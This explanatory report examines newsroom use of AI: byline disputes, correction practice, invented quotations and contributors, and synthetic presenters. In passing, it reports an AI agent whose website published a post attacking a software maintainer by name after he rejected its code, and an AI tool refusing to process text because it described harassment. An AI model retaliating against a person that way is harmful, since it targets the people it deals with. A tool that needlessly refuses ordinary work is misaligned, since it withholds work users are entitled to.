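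McClatchy's labels depend largely on each newsroom's union contract. The *Miami Herald*, whose contract gives reporters control over their bylines, describes a story as "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter. The *Sacramento Bee* names an editor and says AI assisted. Pennsylvania's *Centre Daily Times*, which had no union, credited the original reporter with "Reporting by" and added "Produced with AI assistance". Kathy Vetter, the company's chief of staff for local news, told staff that an AI version may need no AI label if reporters rework it substantially. Reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had already put their names on such stories.

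At all three companies, readers can treat an AI byline as evidence that AI wrote the text, but AI may also have written text that carries a reporter's byline.

### The dispute over AI bylines

Unions have objected both to AI bylines and to their absence. When *Business Insider* published an author page for "Business Insider AI" in October 2025, its union said AI should never write stories. Members feared for the site's reputation and their jobs. Mathias Döpfner, whose company owns the site, conceded when asked about jobs on a visit to the newsroom that AI would replace some "here and there", according to The NewsGuild's *Business Insider attempts AI reporter, human journalists push back*.

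McClatchy tested an AI rewriting tool at the *Centre Daily Times* under a generic AI staff byline, then switched to reporters' names in February 2026. Reporters complained that the company was using their names in place of an AI byline. By May, all seven journalists had signed union cards, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. In Sacramento, 31 of the union's 35 members told management on 27 March that they would withhold their bylines from the tool's stories.

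In both complaints, journalists object to a company using their reputation to sell text they didn't write. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the *Bee* and vice chair of its union, said in CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) that managers "know the public trusts the reporters". She writes about traffic deaths and persuades grieving families to talk to her, but she can't promise them that her employer won't feed the story to a chatbot.

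Vetter's answer is that the facts in a rewritten story come from a reporter's calls and interviews, and she didn't want software to get the credit. She has a point, because a bare "AI" byline on a story about a real investigation would mislead readers too. But Nelson said at the same meeting that McClatchy also needed reporters' names to show "authority" to Google, whose changing algorithms have cut publishers' traffic. Vetter also made it clear that the company would use a reporter's name wherever the contract didn't forbid it, and a byline doesn't mean the reporter vouched for the story if the reporter had no say in using it.

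Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* worried that if they kept their names off AI versions, they would fall behind in the page views that managers track, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

Quinn's comparison with Excel is weaker than Vetter's argument. Excel doesn't invent quotations, and Atassi, who oversees the rewrite desk, says the model makes mistakes most often in quotations. Quinn is more convincing when he says his readers can see that the paper is open about AI. He has written to them repeatedly about his experiments, and critics outside the newsroom were able to attack the rewrite desk because he had described it.

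An AI byline can still let a newsroom avoid naming anyone. *Business Insider* says that "a person" edited each story but doesn't say who. That is tolerable when the company is easy to reach and accepts responsibility in writing, as *Business Insider* does. The *Bee*'s credit is better because it names an editor, discloses the use of AI and leaves out the unwilling reporter. It would be better still if it always named the person who compared the new version with the original.

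### What the published policies add

Several large news organisations do not use AI to write articles. Zach Seward, who runs AI projects at the *New York Times*, told TheWrap that the published article was a "red line". His team uses AI to sort through documents and transcripts and lets staff use it to suggest search headlines.

In May, the *Times* had to correct a false Poilievre quotation that AI had produced at the research stage, where a ban on AI writing doesn't catch such errors. Although its own Canada bureau chief had written the story, the paper reminded freelancers eleven days after the correction that they must not submit anything containing AI-generated material. The *Times* said the reminder was unrelated to the error.

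In August 2023 the Associated Press barred staff from using AI to create publishable content, as Bauder (2023) reported in *AP, other news organizations develop standards for use of artificial intelligence*. But its revised rules, summarised in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), permit AI translation, headlines and story summaries, all of which readers see. A journalist must review every output, and AI may not replace original reporting or source checks. The BBC also announced trials in June 2025 of AI-written summary boxes and of a tool that puts local reporters' copy into BBC style. In both trials a journalist reviews the text before publication.

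The *Guardian* is more specific than the others about what happens after a mistake. Under Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026), amended in March, journalists must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Significant corrections go through the readers' editor, who also handles complaints, and a complainant who disagrees with the decision can appeal to a review panel. The code binds freelancers as well as staff. The process doesn't depend on who or what wrote the story, so a reader with a complaint doesn't have to prove that AI was involved. The paper now requires all staff to take AI training, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*.

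A cautious alternative is to publish no AI text. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, uses AI to search state legislature records for oddities, which it passes to reporters around the state as tips. Its chief executive, Neil Chase, compares these tips to scribbles in a notebook. A wrong tip wastes a reporter's time but does not reach readers.

A defect of all these policies is that the publisher can change them at will. McClatchy removed its public AI guidelines from the *Herald*'s website in April 2026, during the argument over its rewriting tool. On 7 April it also stopped automatically adding an AI notice to the explainers written for Google, so reporters had to remember to add one. The *Bee*'s policy remained, but in it the paper assured readers that its automated content did not use the kind of AI that can make up facts. That may have been true of the template programs the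 policy described, but Claude is a language model and can make up facts.

Unions have therefore tried to write the rules into contracts. At the *New York Times*, management struck out or altered most of the union's AI proposals in April, including one requiring human oversight of any use of AI, although the paper's own principles already require human review. Managers want flexibility because the technology is changing, and ProPublica's Tyson Evans gave CJR the same reason for refusing guarantees in a multiyear contract. That is a fair concern about particular tools, but it is harder to see why a publisher would need flexibility over whether to check its stories.

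### Three sets of errors

The best-documented correction of AI copy, and one of the earliest, took place at the technology site CNET. In November 2022 CNET began using an AI tool to write basic explainers on personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. The site published 77 of these stories, about 1% of its output in the period. After an outsider pointed out factual errors in one story, the team audited all 77 and corrected 41, according to Tobitt. CNET paused the tool, changed the byline and made its AI notice easier to see.

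Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said only a small number of the 41 corrected stories needed substantial correction, while several others had incomplete company names, transposed digits or vague wording. Today's models make fewer such mistakes than CNET's did, but an editor had worked on all 77 stories before publication, and more than half still needed correcting. Guglielmo called the tool's output a draft for editors to improve, and they may have improved its clarity without checking each figure against a source.

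McClatchy's best-known AI error occurred in April 2026, when the *Sacramento Bee* used its rewriting tool on a story about sexual assault allegations against the congressman Eric Swalwell, who later resigned. One sentence in the AI version mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters who had worked on the original reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. The paper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction, an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

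Greg Farmer, the company's executive vice president for local news, gave a milder account. He said the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one statement. Even on his version, a reader could have credited one woman with another's account. The *Guardian*'s code requires a clarification when a piece misleads, which would cover such a mix-up. The *Bee* edited the article without adding a note, so it did not alert people who had read the first version.

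The model can take every detail from the original story and still attach one to the wrong person. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", and Lange understands that it isn't supposed to draw on anything beyond the links it receives, but neither safeguard prevents this error. It is also unusually hard for the original reporters to see because they recognise every detail. To find it, they have to check who said each one.

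*CJR* suggests that the AI tool adds work, since reporters must now look for mistakes they would never have introduced. The *Bee*'s evening roundups have also confused the days of the week, which does little harm but suggests that reviewers were skimming. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error also got through when the *Daily Beast* tried AI for its 150-word news summaries, despite the site's safeguards.

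Politico's management argued that some AI output was not journalism. During the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, the site ran AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage. It also offered paying subscribers a "Report Builder", which wrote 500-word policy reports with headlines and citations to Politico reporters' work. Both produced errors. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and the union says the company quietly removed such mistakes without following its usual corrections procedure, according to Talking Biz News.

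The union took the company to arbitration, a private hearing with a binding outcome. Joe Schatz, a deputy editor-in-chief, said there that the Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom" and that he would not publish its output as an article "because it's not an article" (quoted in MediaPost's *AI Fail*). His position is understandable, since a subscriber who asks a tool for a report on farm subsidies gets something closer to a search result than to a news story, and no editor could read every report in advance.

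But the reports carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists, and subscribers were paying for Politico's reliability. If such a report doesn't count as an article, nobody has a duty to check or correct it, and a publisher could avoid both duties for any AI text by moving the software to another department. Defamation law would not recognise the distinction between a report and an article either.

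The arbitrator ruled against Politico on 26 November 2025. He found that it had launched both tools without the 60 days' notice, the bargaining and the human oversight that its union contract required, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. After months of further talks, Politico agreed to close the Report Builder and not to bring back the summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

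These accounts come from the side that won, and the remark about accuracy concerns tools from 2024. A better model would have made fewer errors, but Politico would still have broken its promise of human oversight. The case depended on that promise being in the contract. The union could not have enforced the same words if they had appeared only in a policy on the website. A subscriber who had relied on a faulty report could not have brought the case either, because the contract was between Politico and its journalists.

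### What a useful correction contains

A correction of AI copy should give readers four pieces of information. The table shows which of these the publisher supplied in each of five cases. One case is a *New York Times* book review from January 2026, into which an AI tool had inserted language from a *Guardian* review of the same book.

| Case | Did it state the error? | Did it say AI produced the error? | Did it say which check failed? | Did it check similar stories? |
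|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET explainers, 2023 | Yes, on 41 stories | Yes | Only in general terms | Yes, all 77 |
| Politico's Live Summaries, 2024 | No | No | No | None announced |
| *New York Times* book review, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the reviewer's own | Yes, his earlier reviews |
| *Sacramento Bee* rewrite, 2026 | No | No | No | None announced |
| *New York Times* Poilievre quotation, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the reporter's | None announced |

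A correction states the error first, with the right version beside it, because people who read the original need to know what was wrong and won't find out if the sentence is just deleted.

When a correction discloses that an AI model misattributed a statement, readers know to look for the same kind of error in other stories from that tool, whereas they can assume that a reporter's misheard name is an isolated mistake. However, a publisher may be tempted to blame the software to avoid responsibility, and a notice that reads only "an AI tool caused this error" does sound like an excuse.

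The remedy is to add the check that was missed. A model will always make some mistakes, and whether they reach print depends on what people do afterwards. The *Times* covered this in one sentence about what its reporter should have checked. A notice can do this without naming anyone. Readers would learn more from "The editor compared the draft with the press release but not with the court file" than from a name, and the newsroom would know what to change.

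After an outsider found errors in one CNET article, the company's audit found about 40 others that needed correcting. Stories produced with the same tool, instructions and kind of review tend to fail in the same ways, so an error in one is a reason to check the rest.

An editor who doesn't have time to recheck every story can check a random sample. If she had properly checked ten of CNET's 77 stories, chosen at random, the chance that all ten would be clean was less than one in 4,000. A small sample is much worse at finding rare errors. If one story in twenty is wrong, ten random stories will all be clean about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An editor who reports finding no other problems should therefore also say how many stories she checked.

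For the Swalwell story, the *Bee* could have put a short note like this at the foot of the page: "An earlier version attributed one woman's account to another. An AI tool combined the two when it rewrote our reporters' story, and the reporters who reviewed it did not compare each statement with its source. We have since rechecked the other AI versions of our stories on these allegations." A correction to a wrong weekday in an evening roundup only needs to give the right day.

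### Personas and the missing publisher

Readers may not know to ask about an AI tool when the byline is an AI persona. In November 2023 the website Futurism revealed that *Sports Illustrated* had credited product reviews to people who did not exist. The portrait of one, supposedly a keen outdoorsman, was for sale on a site for AI-generated faces.

The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, said the reviews came from an outside company, AdVon Commerce. AdVon said humans had written them, some under pen names for privacy, but it would not name the writers. Two of Futurism's sources said AI had written the content, which Arena denied. Arena removed the reviews and ended the partnership.

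A publisher can rule out invented bylines, such as that of an outdoorsman credited with reviewing volleyballs, by setting rules in advance for outside content and pseudonyms. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* says in its AI policy that it expects other news organisations whose work it publishes to follow compatible rules on AI, and that it periodically reviews their practice. The *Guardian* allows pseudonyms only in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to the writer's safety, and with a senior editor's permission. It says readers should be told when it has withheld an identity.

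We News, a site that covers Canada and the world, is more open about its personas and labels the profiles of its "journalists" as AI-generated, including that of its editor-in-chief, "Gordon Halloway". It has 121 "AI correspondents", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026), which cites the northern newspaper *Nunatsiaq News*. Its biography of "Leah Qammaniq" describes her as an Inuk journalist raised in Nunavut, and two other correspondents have invented First Nations or Dene backgrounds. Their stories are largely reworded versions of reports by CBC, *Nunatsiaq News* and other real newsrooms.

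Observers disagree about how well the labels work. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) calls the labelling clear. Ahmed Al-Rawi, who studies disinformation at Simon Fraser University, thinks a realistic face beside a story will mislead anyone who doesn't read the small print. A made-up childhood in Nunavut makes this worse, because it implies first-hand knowledge that an AI doesn't have, even when it is labelled.

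Even if every reader understood the labels, one of the personas could rewrite a court report and confuse the defendant with a witness, and the witness might struggle to get the error corrected. When *Nunatsiaq News* emailed the address on the site in September, the message bounced, as did one from the Canadian Press a few weeks later. The Canadian Press also tried the site's chat function, where all the personas returned error messages. CBC got no answer to several emails. The site's listed owner is a company in Hong Kong, and its hosting provider is in France.

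Paul Deegan of the publishers' group News Media Canada said that suing across those borders would be slow and expensive for the newsrooms whose work the site copies. It would be harder still for a witness with an ordinary income. If CBC had made the original mistake and corrected it, the witness would still have to get the site's copy changed.

A person with a complaint would have done better with *Sports Illustrated*, which hid its use of personas, than with We News, which discloses it. *Sports Illustrated* had a publisher with an office, as well as a reputation and advertisers to lose, and the reviews were taken down after the story broke. We News gives its readers no one to contact. It was still online in October, though Google appeared to have dropped it from its search results.

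## Invented quotations, sources and contributors

We News knew that its correspondents did not exist. More often, publishers unknowingly print invented material because a tool or contributor supplied it and nobody checked it.

An editor has to trace each fact and quotation to a source outside the draft, and also has to know who the contributor is, because some reporting leaves no document to check. If a freelancer describes a conversation in a stranger's kitchen, the editor may have only the freelancer's word for it, and can't rely on that without knowing that the freelancer is a real person.

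### Quotations nobody spoke

On Friday 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting library for the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what he took to be an AI agent, and a blog post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website. The story included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog, including a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". He had not written this, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

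Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took the blame. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had been working in bed with a fever and wanted to pull exact passages from the blog. An experimental AI tool refused the text because it described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Searching the blog for any phrase from the quotations would have taken seconds, but he admitted that he never compared them with it, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

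According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, Shambaugh instead suspected that a tool had failed to open his blog, because it blocks AI scrapers, and had made something up. Edwards's explanation is more worrying for newsrooms because, if he is right, ChatGPT had access to the real words.

Shambaugh himself spotted the false quotations. 404 Media reported that the article came down later the same Friday, but TheWrap dated its removal to 15 February, when the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a retraction and apologised to Shambaugh. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

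Peter Vandermeersch's false quotations went unnoticed for longer. He had edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and run the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the company's "Journalism and Society" fellow, a role that included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. In March 2026 *NRC* reported fake quotations in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written as a fellow, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026).

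Vandermeersch used ChatGPT and other AI tools to summarise long reports, then wrote from the summaries without checking the originals. Desmarais reported in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (2026) that seven people told *NRC* they had never said the words Vandermeersch attributed to them. Months earlier, Vandermeersch had noticed invented quotations in two articles but corrected neither. If he had published corrections, he or an editor might have checked the other pieces.

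A freelancer, Menno van den Bos, uncovered the invented quotations. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch, and the *Irish Independent* took down a number of his articles, according to Briefly's *Mediahuis suspends former Irish boss Peter Vandermeersch*. One of the people he had misquoted wrote in *CJR* about searching for a remark about "immersive knowledge" that they could not remember making. Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The *CJR* writer replied, rightly, that nobody can paraphrase a statement that does not exist. Removing the quotation marks would only have made the invention harder to find.

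In the *New York Times* case, the reporter asked an AI tool to find recent public remarks by Pierre Poilievre. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like a transcript, according to the newspaper's statement in Cyca (2026), *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The reporter did not check it against the video. The invented quotation changed Poilievre's policy as well as his tone. In it, he called on "turncoats" who had joined the governing Liberals to resign that night and stand for election again, whereas in the real speech he proposed that voters should be able to petition to remove such members.

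The article went online on 14 April and also ran on page A7 of the print edition, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The next day, a reader named Iris told the reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, on the social network Bluesky that she couldn't find the remark in Poilievre's March speeches. The *Times* corrected it on 1 May, 17 days after publication. A spokesperson explained that Stevis-Gridneff did not use Bluesky regularly. The newspaper has announced no penalty for her.

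### Books and experts that do not exist

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a supplement with a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The authors were real, and each invented title came with a plausible description. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used AI to prepare the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had run the same supplement a few days earlier.

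Two days after the *Sun-Times* published the supplement, the novelist Min Jin Lee told her followers that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and had no plans to, according to PEN America (2025), a writers' organisation. The website 404 Media reported the story first. Journalists then found other doubtful material in the supplement, including a quotation from a Cornell University "food anthropologist" who was not listed in the university's staff directory.

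Buscaglia, King Features and the newspapers could each have caught the mistake by looking up the titles in a library catalogue, which might have taken fifteen minutes. The *Sun-Times* admitted that its editors hadn't reviewed the supplement before publication, and that the paper hadn't told readers an outside company had made it. The newspaper had lost a fifth of its staff to a buyout two months earlier, but a larger staff would not have helped if none of them reviewed the supplement.

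King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, who said he was "completely at fault". The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its digital edition and now requires licensed material to meet the newspaper's own standards and carry the supplier's name.

Invented sources are harder to catch when they answer reporters' questions. In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* quoted "Tamara Harema", who said she and other stranded travellers had chartered a plane out of the Middle East. The investigative group Bellingcat found no such flight, and her photograph appeared to be AI-generated. The newspaper eventually removed the photograph, according to DutchNews. A supposed art therapist, "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", appeared more than 30 times in outlets such as *Forbes* and *Glamour* before a service that connects journalists with experts deleted her profile, Tobitt reports.

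A reporter could match every word from such a source to an email and still not know who sent it. The *Telegraph* had a phone call with its invented banker, so hearing a voice doesn't establish who is speaking either.

### Contributors no editor had met

*Wired* published a story by "Margaux Blanchard" in May 2025 and took it down soon afterwards, when the author made an unusual request about payment. After examining the story more closely, the magazine concluded that AI had fabricated it. It conceded that the story had not received a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review, which first-time contributors should generally get.

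Other publications removed their Blanchard articles only that August, after Jacob Furedi, the editor of *Dispatch*, received a suspicious pitch and alerted Press Gazette. Its reporters could not trace most of the people named in her stories. *Business Insider* had published two of her first-person essays. It took them down, reviewed its other essays and removed 38 in total because it doubted who had written them or whether they were true. It also deleted 19 author pages. Nobody has shown that AI wrote all 38 essays, and the site found no problems with its news stories.

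"Daniel Robson" appeared more than two dozen times in Canadian publications as a journalist specialising in extremism and crime. In September 2026 he offered an investigation to the Turkish news site Türkiye Today. Its managing editor, Ilker Sezer, asked for a video call, which Robson refused. Sezer then found that Robson's evidence did not hold up and that his portrait was probably AI-generated. He also noticed that the articles fiercely defended the Moroccan state and attacked its critics. Robson had dealt with the Canadian editors almost entirely by email, according to Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026).

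On 24 September, Policy Options (2026), a Canadian public affairs magazine, announced that it had removed an article by Robson because it could not resolve its concerns about his identity. The article had been online since the previous year, as had three of his opinion pieces in the *Ottawa Citizen*. The *Citizen*'s editors asked to meet him after Türkiye Today contacted them. Robson gave dental surgery and a family visit to France as reasons he could not meet, then took offence and stopped replying.

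Les Perreaux, the editor-in-chief of Policy Options, had accepted Robson partly because other Canadian outlets had published him. He calls this a "trust cascade", in which each publication becomes a credential for the next. The reading list spread in much the same way, because newspapers trusted King Features, which trusted Buscaglia. A column under a false name also reached Florida's *Port St Joe Star* this way. Its publisher ran it unchecked because it came from a think tank that regularly sent him material. OpenAI traced the column to an operation run from Iran that had placed almost 100 articles under seven fake bylines.

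Robson's cooperation during nearly a month of editing also reassured Perreaux. Before language models, that was reasonable evidence of good faith because an impostor would have had to spend hours rewriting the piece, but a chatbot can now produce a polite and competent revision in a minute. Perreaux told The Canadian Press that AI was an "accelerant" and that the larger problem was the person pretending to be someone else. But AI made the pretence much easier, so editors need evidence of good faith that an impostor can't generate with AI.

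Payment sometimes provides that evidence. The *Mississippi Free Press*, like *Wired*, became suspicious of a columnist in April 2026 only when the name on an invoice did not match the byline. The *Ottawa Citizen* did not pay Robson, so he never had to send an invoice. But payment isn't a reliable test. *Science* paid £1,000 to someone who impersonated the British journalist Caroline Williams by email. It discovered the fraud three months after publication, through the real Williams's online warnings. The magazine found no specific errors in the article, but two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories.

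The *Citizen* now requires new opinion writers to live in Ottawa or visit often, meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photograph. These rules would have stopped Robson, but they also exclude an expert who lives in Yellowknife. The newspaper would exclude fewer people if it instead required a video call, a reference from an editor it contacts independently, and a phone call to someone quoted in the piece. The person impersonating Williams might have passed a reference check, since Williams's references are real, but would have struggled if the newspaper had called a number published by one of Williams's regular employers.

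### Who noticed, and who took the blame

Outsiders uncovered most of the inventions. Shambaugh and Min Jin Lee could see them at once because they knew what they had written. Iris looked through the speeches, while van den Bos checked the publications that Vandermeersch claimed to quote. Sezer worked for a newsroom that had not yet published Robson and still had a reason to doubt him. *Wired* is the main exception, though it was alerted by a payment request rather than by an editor's doubts about the text.

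A publisher therefore needs to hear from these people quickly. Ars Technica withdrew its story within two days, while Iris's question went unanswered for more than two weeks because she asked it on a network the reporter seldom checked. Editors could also warn one another. When Kevin Edwards of the *Mississippi Free Press* looked into his false columnist, he found another editor who had already caught the same person. If that editor had published a warning, Edwards might have found it with a quick search and not run the column.

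Written rules already prohibited most of the false quotations and the reading list. Fisher said in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) that his site allowed AI-generated material only if it was clearly labelled and there for demonstration. Mediahuis's chief executive said in The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI* that the company had "strict rules" requiring care and human oversight. King Features barred its writers from creating content with AI. The *New York Times* requires any use of generative AI to start from facts that its journalists have vetted, which a reporter does not do when she asks AI to find a speech she has not yet seen.

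Those rules depended on people following them when tired, rushed or enthusiastic. Ars Technica has since banned the use of AI to generate, extract or summarise anything that it attributes to a named source. This is an improvement because it prohibits the step that went wrong, but an editor still cannot tell from the finished draft whether the reporter obeyed. A rule requiring a link or a recording for every quotation would be easier to enforce, since an editor can see when one is missing.

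Individuals usually bore the consequences. Edwards lost his job, Buscaglia lost his client, and Vandermeersch lost his fellowship, at least temporarily. The *Times*' note on the Poilievre quotation did not mention the editors who had handled the story. Cyca argues that dismissing a freelancer lets a publisher look principled without examining its own procedures. She contrasts the bureau chief's treatment with that of the freelance reviewer the *Times* dropped for using AI. According to the memo in Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, the newspaper limits freelancers to using AI for tasks such as broad brainstorming. But the newspaper would not tell Cyca whether it can publish AI-generated text that somebody has checked.

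There is a good case for holding the reporter responsible. A reporter who puts words in quotation marks is promising that someone said them, and Edwards and Vandermeersch both knew that AI invents things. But editors also approve stories, and their role often goes unexplained. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* asks whether anyone at the site compared quotations with their sources before publication, a question Fisher's note does not address.

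Editors have been more open about false contributors, perhaps because there was no employee to discipline. Kevin Edwards wrote that "the mistake was mine", and Perreaux said he regretted not checking Robson's identity and background more thoroughly. These admissions are more useful than firing someone because other editors can act on them.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Publishers often promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves AI output before anyone relies on it. At Ars Technica, Mediahuis and the *New York Times*, an experienced journalist read each false quotation before publishing it, which kept that promise only in the weakest sense. The Irish Times (2026) wrote that Vandermeersch, who was 65, "knows pretty much everything there is to know about journalism".

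His expertise did not protect him because he judged the words without checking their source. He later warned that language models produce "irresistible quotes". People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they can check it, which psychologists call automation bias. Fluent writing makes this worse because it lacks the vague phrases and awkward gaps that editors learn to query when a human writer hasn't understood a report.

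A second reviewer helps only if that person looks at different evidence. Suppose a reporter and an editor each catch 80% of false quotations. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if both read the same convincing draft and neither opens the source, they will tend to miss the same quotations, and close to 20% could get through. In practice the share could be much higher, because nobody can recognise 80% of well-made false quotations by reading them.

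Human review works when the reviewer asks the writer for evidence beyond the text. Sezer asked for a video call. Editors at *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, asked freelancers for their sources and received fake phone numbers and broken links. In 2025 they delayed an issue rather than print seven articles they strongly suspected AI had written. Such successes seldom become news, so no one can tell from published scandals how often review fails.

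A simple program without AI can do part of the comparison by searching a transcript for each phrase that the draft puts in quotation marks and stopping the draft if any phrase has no match. This would have caught the false quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog and Poilievre's speech if someone had given the program the real text. It would not have caught "Tamara Harema", whose words presumably matched the reporter's notes.

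Dylan Freedman and James O'Toole of the *New York Times* described a broader version of this approach at a 2026 conference. They want to design tools so that an unsupported claim cannot reach the page looking like a verified one, so they require the output to include citations and source links, according to Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026). Freedman accepts more risk in tools that only reporters use, because the reporter filters the output. The Poilievre quotation came from a tool used this way, and the reporter did not catch the error.

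### What it costs to check one paragraph

Consider an invented paragraph that AI has drafted from a council's minutes, a finance report and a two-hour recording:

"The council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library in March, saving £140,000 a year. Visits to the branch, which opened in 1974, have fallen by about a third in five years. 'We cannot keep heating an empty building,' said Ruth Adeyemi, who chairs the finance committee. More than 2,000 people have signed a petition against the closure."

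It reads like ordinary local news and contains eight claims to check. The times below are estimates for an editor who did not attend the meeting.

| Claim | Where the editor looks | What she finds | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote was 6–3 on Tuesday | Minutes | Correct | 2 |
| The library will close in March | Text of the resolution | Correct | 1 |
| Closure saves £140,000 a year | Finance report | Wrong: the saving is over two years | 4 |
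| The branch opened in 1974 | All three sources, then the library's website | No support, so she cuts it | 5 |
| Visits fell by about a third in five years | Table in the finance report | Correct: from 41,200 to 27,900, or 32% | 3 |
| Adeyemi's quotation | Recording | Wrong: she said the building was "half empty most afternoons" | 8 |
| Adeyemi chairs the finance committee | Council website | Correct | 1 |
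| More than 2,000 people signed | Petition page | Correct: 2,114 | 2 |

The check takes 26 minutes. An editor at Maastricht University's newspaper spent a similar time, half an hour, following the links in a Google AI answer about a bishop's resignation and found a much more complex story, according to Observant's *Made-up stuff* (2026).

If prompting the tool takes two minutes, checking the draft takes 26 and fixing the errors takes four, the AI-drafted paragraph takes 32 minutes. A reporter working by hand would need roughly the same 26 minutes to find the facts and perhaps 12 to write them up, or 38 in total, so AI saves six minutes. A newsroom that skipped the check would spend two minutes and appear to save 36, but 30 of those minutes would come from skipping the checks and corrections.

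If confirming a fact takes as long as finding it, AI saves six minutes regardless of how long the check takes. That is the 12 minutes of writing time minus two for prompting and four for repairs. If the draft has no errors, the saving is ten minutes, but the editor has to do the check to know that. Confirming a figure can be quicker than finding it, which favours AI. But the editor spent five minutes looking for support for the 1974 date, which a reporter working from the documents would never have written.

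AI could save more time if it made checking easier. If the tool gave a page number or timestamp for every claim, the check might take 13 minutes instead of 26. The whole job would then take 19 minutes, half as long as working by hand. The editor would still have to open each link. The *Times* reporter's tool gave her a link to a real speech alongside a quotation that Poilievre never spoke.

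## AI presenters and synthetic voices

A synthetic voice will sound equally confident reading the paragraph about the Mill Lane library whether or not an editor has checked it against the minutes and the recording. Speech also introduces errors of its own, and listeners find it harder than readers do to notice a label or find out later that a story was wrong.

### From script to broadcast

Production starts with a script written by a journalist, a language model or both. Text-to-speech software expands the script's numbers and abbreviations into words, predicts how a speaker would pronounce and time the words, and generates the audio. A stock voice may belong to nobody in particular. To clone a particular person's voice, a developer gives the software recordings of that person, and a few minutes of clean audio can be enough. If the item needs an on-screen presenter, another program generates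 video of one whose lips and expression follow the audio.

A mistake in the script passes through all of this uncorrected. The voice can add others, for example by reading "£1.5m" as metres or mispronouncing a surname so that it sounds like someone else's. Listeners also can't hear quotation marks, so a headline such as *Library "a waste of money"*, which reports somebody's opinion in print, sounds like the station's own view. An animated figure may smile while reporting a fatal crash, or stand in a generated street that no reporter visited. The station's playout system can also broadcast yesterday's file after everyone has approved today's.

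An editor who has approved only the script therefore hasn't checked the item. Somebody also needs to listen to it, which takes only three minutes for a three-minute bulletin.

### Who wrote the words

The greatest risk comes from software that writes a script and reads it aloud without anyone checking it first. A synthetic voice that reads a published article is much safer, partly because a listener who doubts a sentence can look it up. Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that the *New Yorker* uses AI voices this way and that its editor, David Remnick, has said readers largely embraced them.

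KSAT, a television station in San Antonio, Texas, planned a more limited use of AI for a 1 p.m. newscast due to start on 14 September 2026. Reporters would present their own stories and a human forecaster would do the weather, while an AI voice would read some of the short teases in between, according to Keys (2026), in *Texas TV station KSAT to use artifical intelligence "anchor" voices*. Even a short tease can do harm. "Coming up, the teacher who stole from her school" may defame a teacher whom police have only charged, so an editor needs to approve that line whether a person or an AI voice reads it.

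Scripts read by human presenters can also go unchecked. On the morning of 5 December 2025, six bulletins on the Adelaide radio stations Triple M and SAFM wrongly named Dylan Hogarth, a newspaper reporter, as a man accused of attacking police officers with a hammer and escaping from custody. They urged listeners to call the emergency number if they saw him. Hogarth had written about the manhunt, and the stations had lifted details from his article and apparently used his byline as the suspect's name, according to Lee (2025), in *SCA's newsroom AI rollout hits its first major crisis*.

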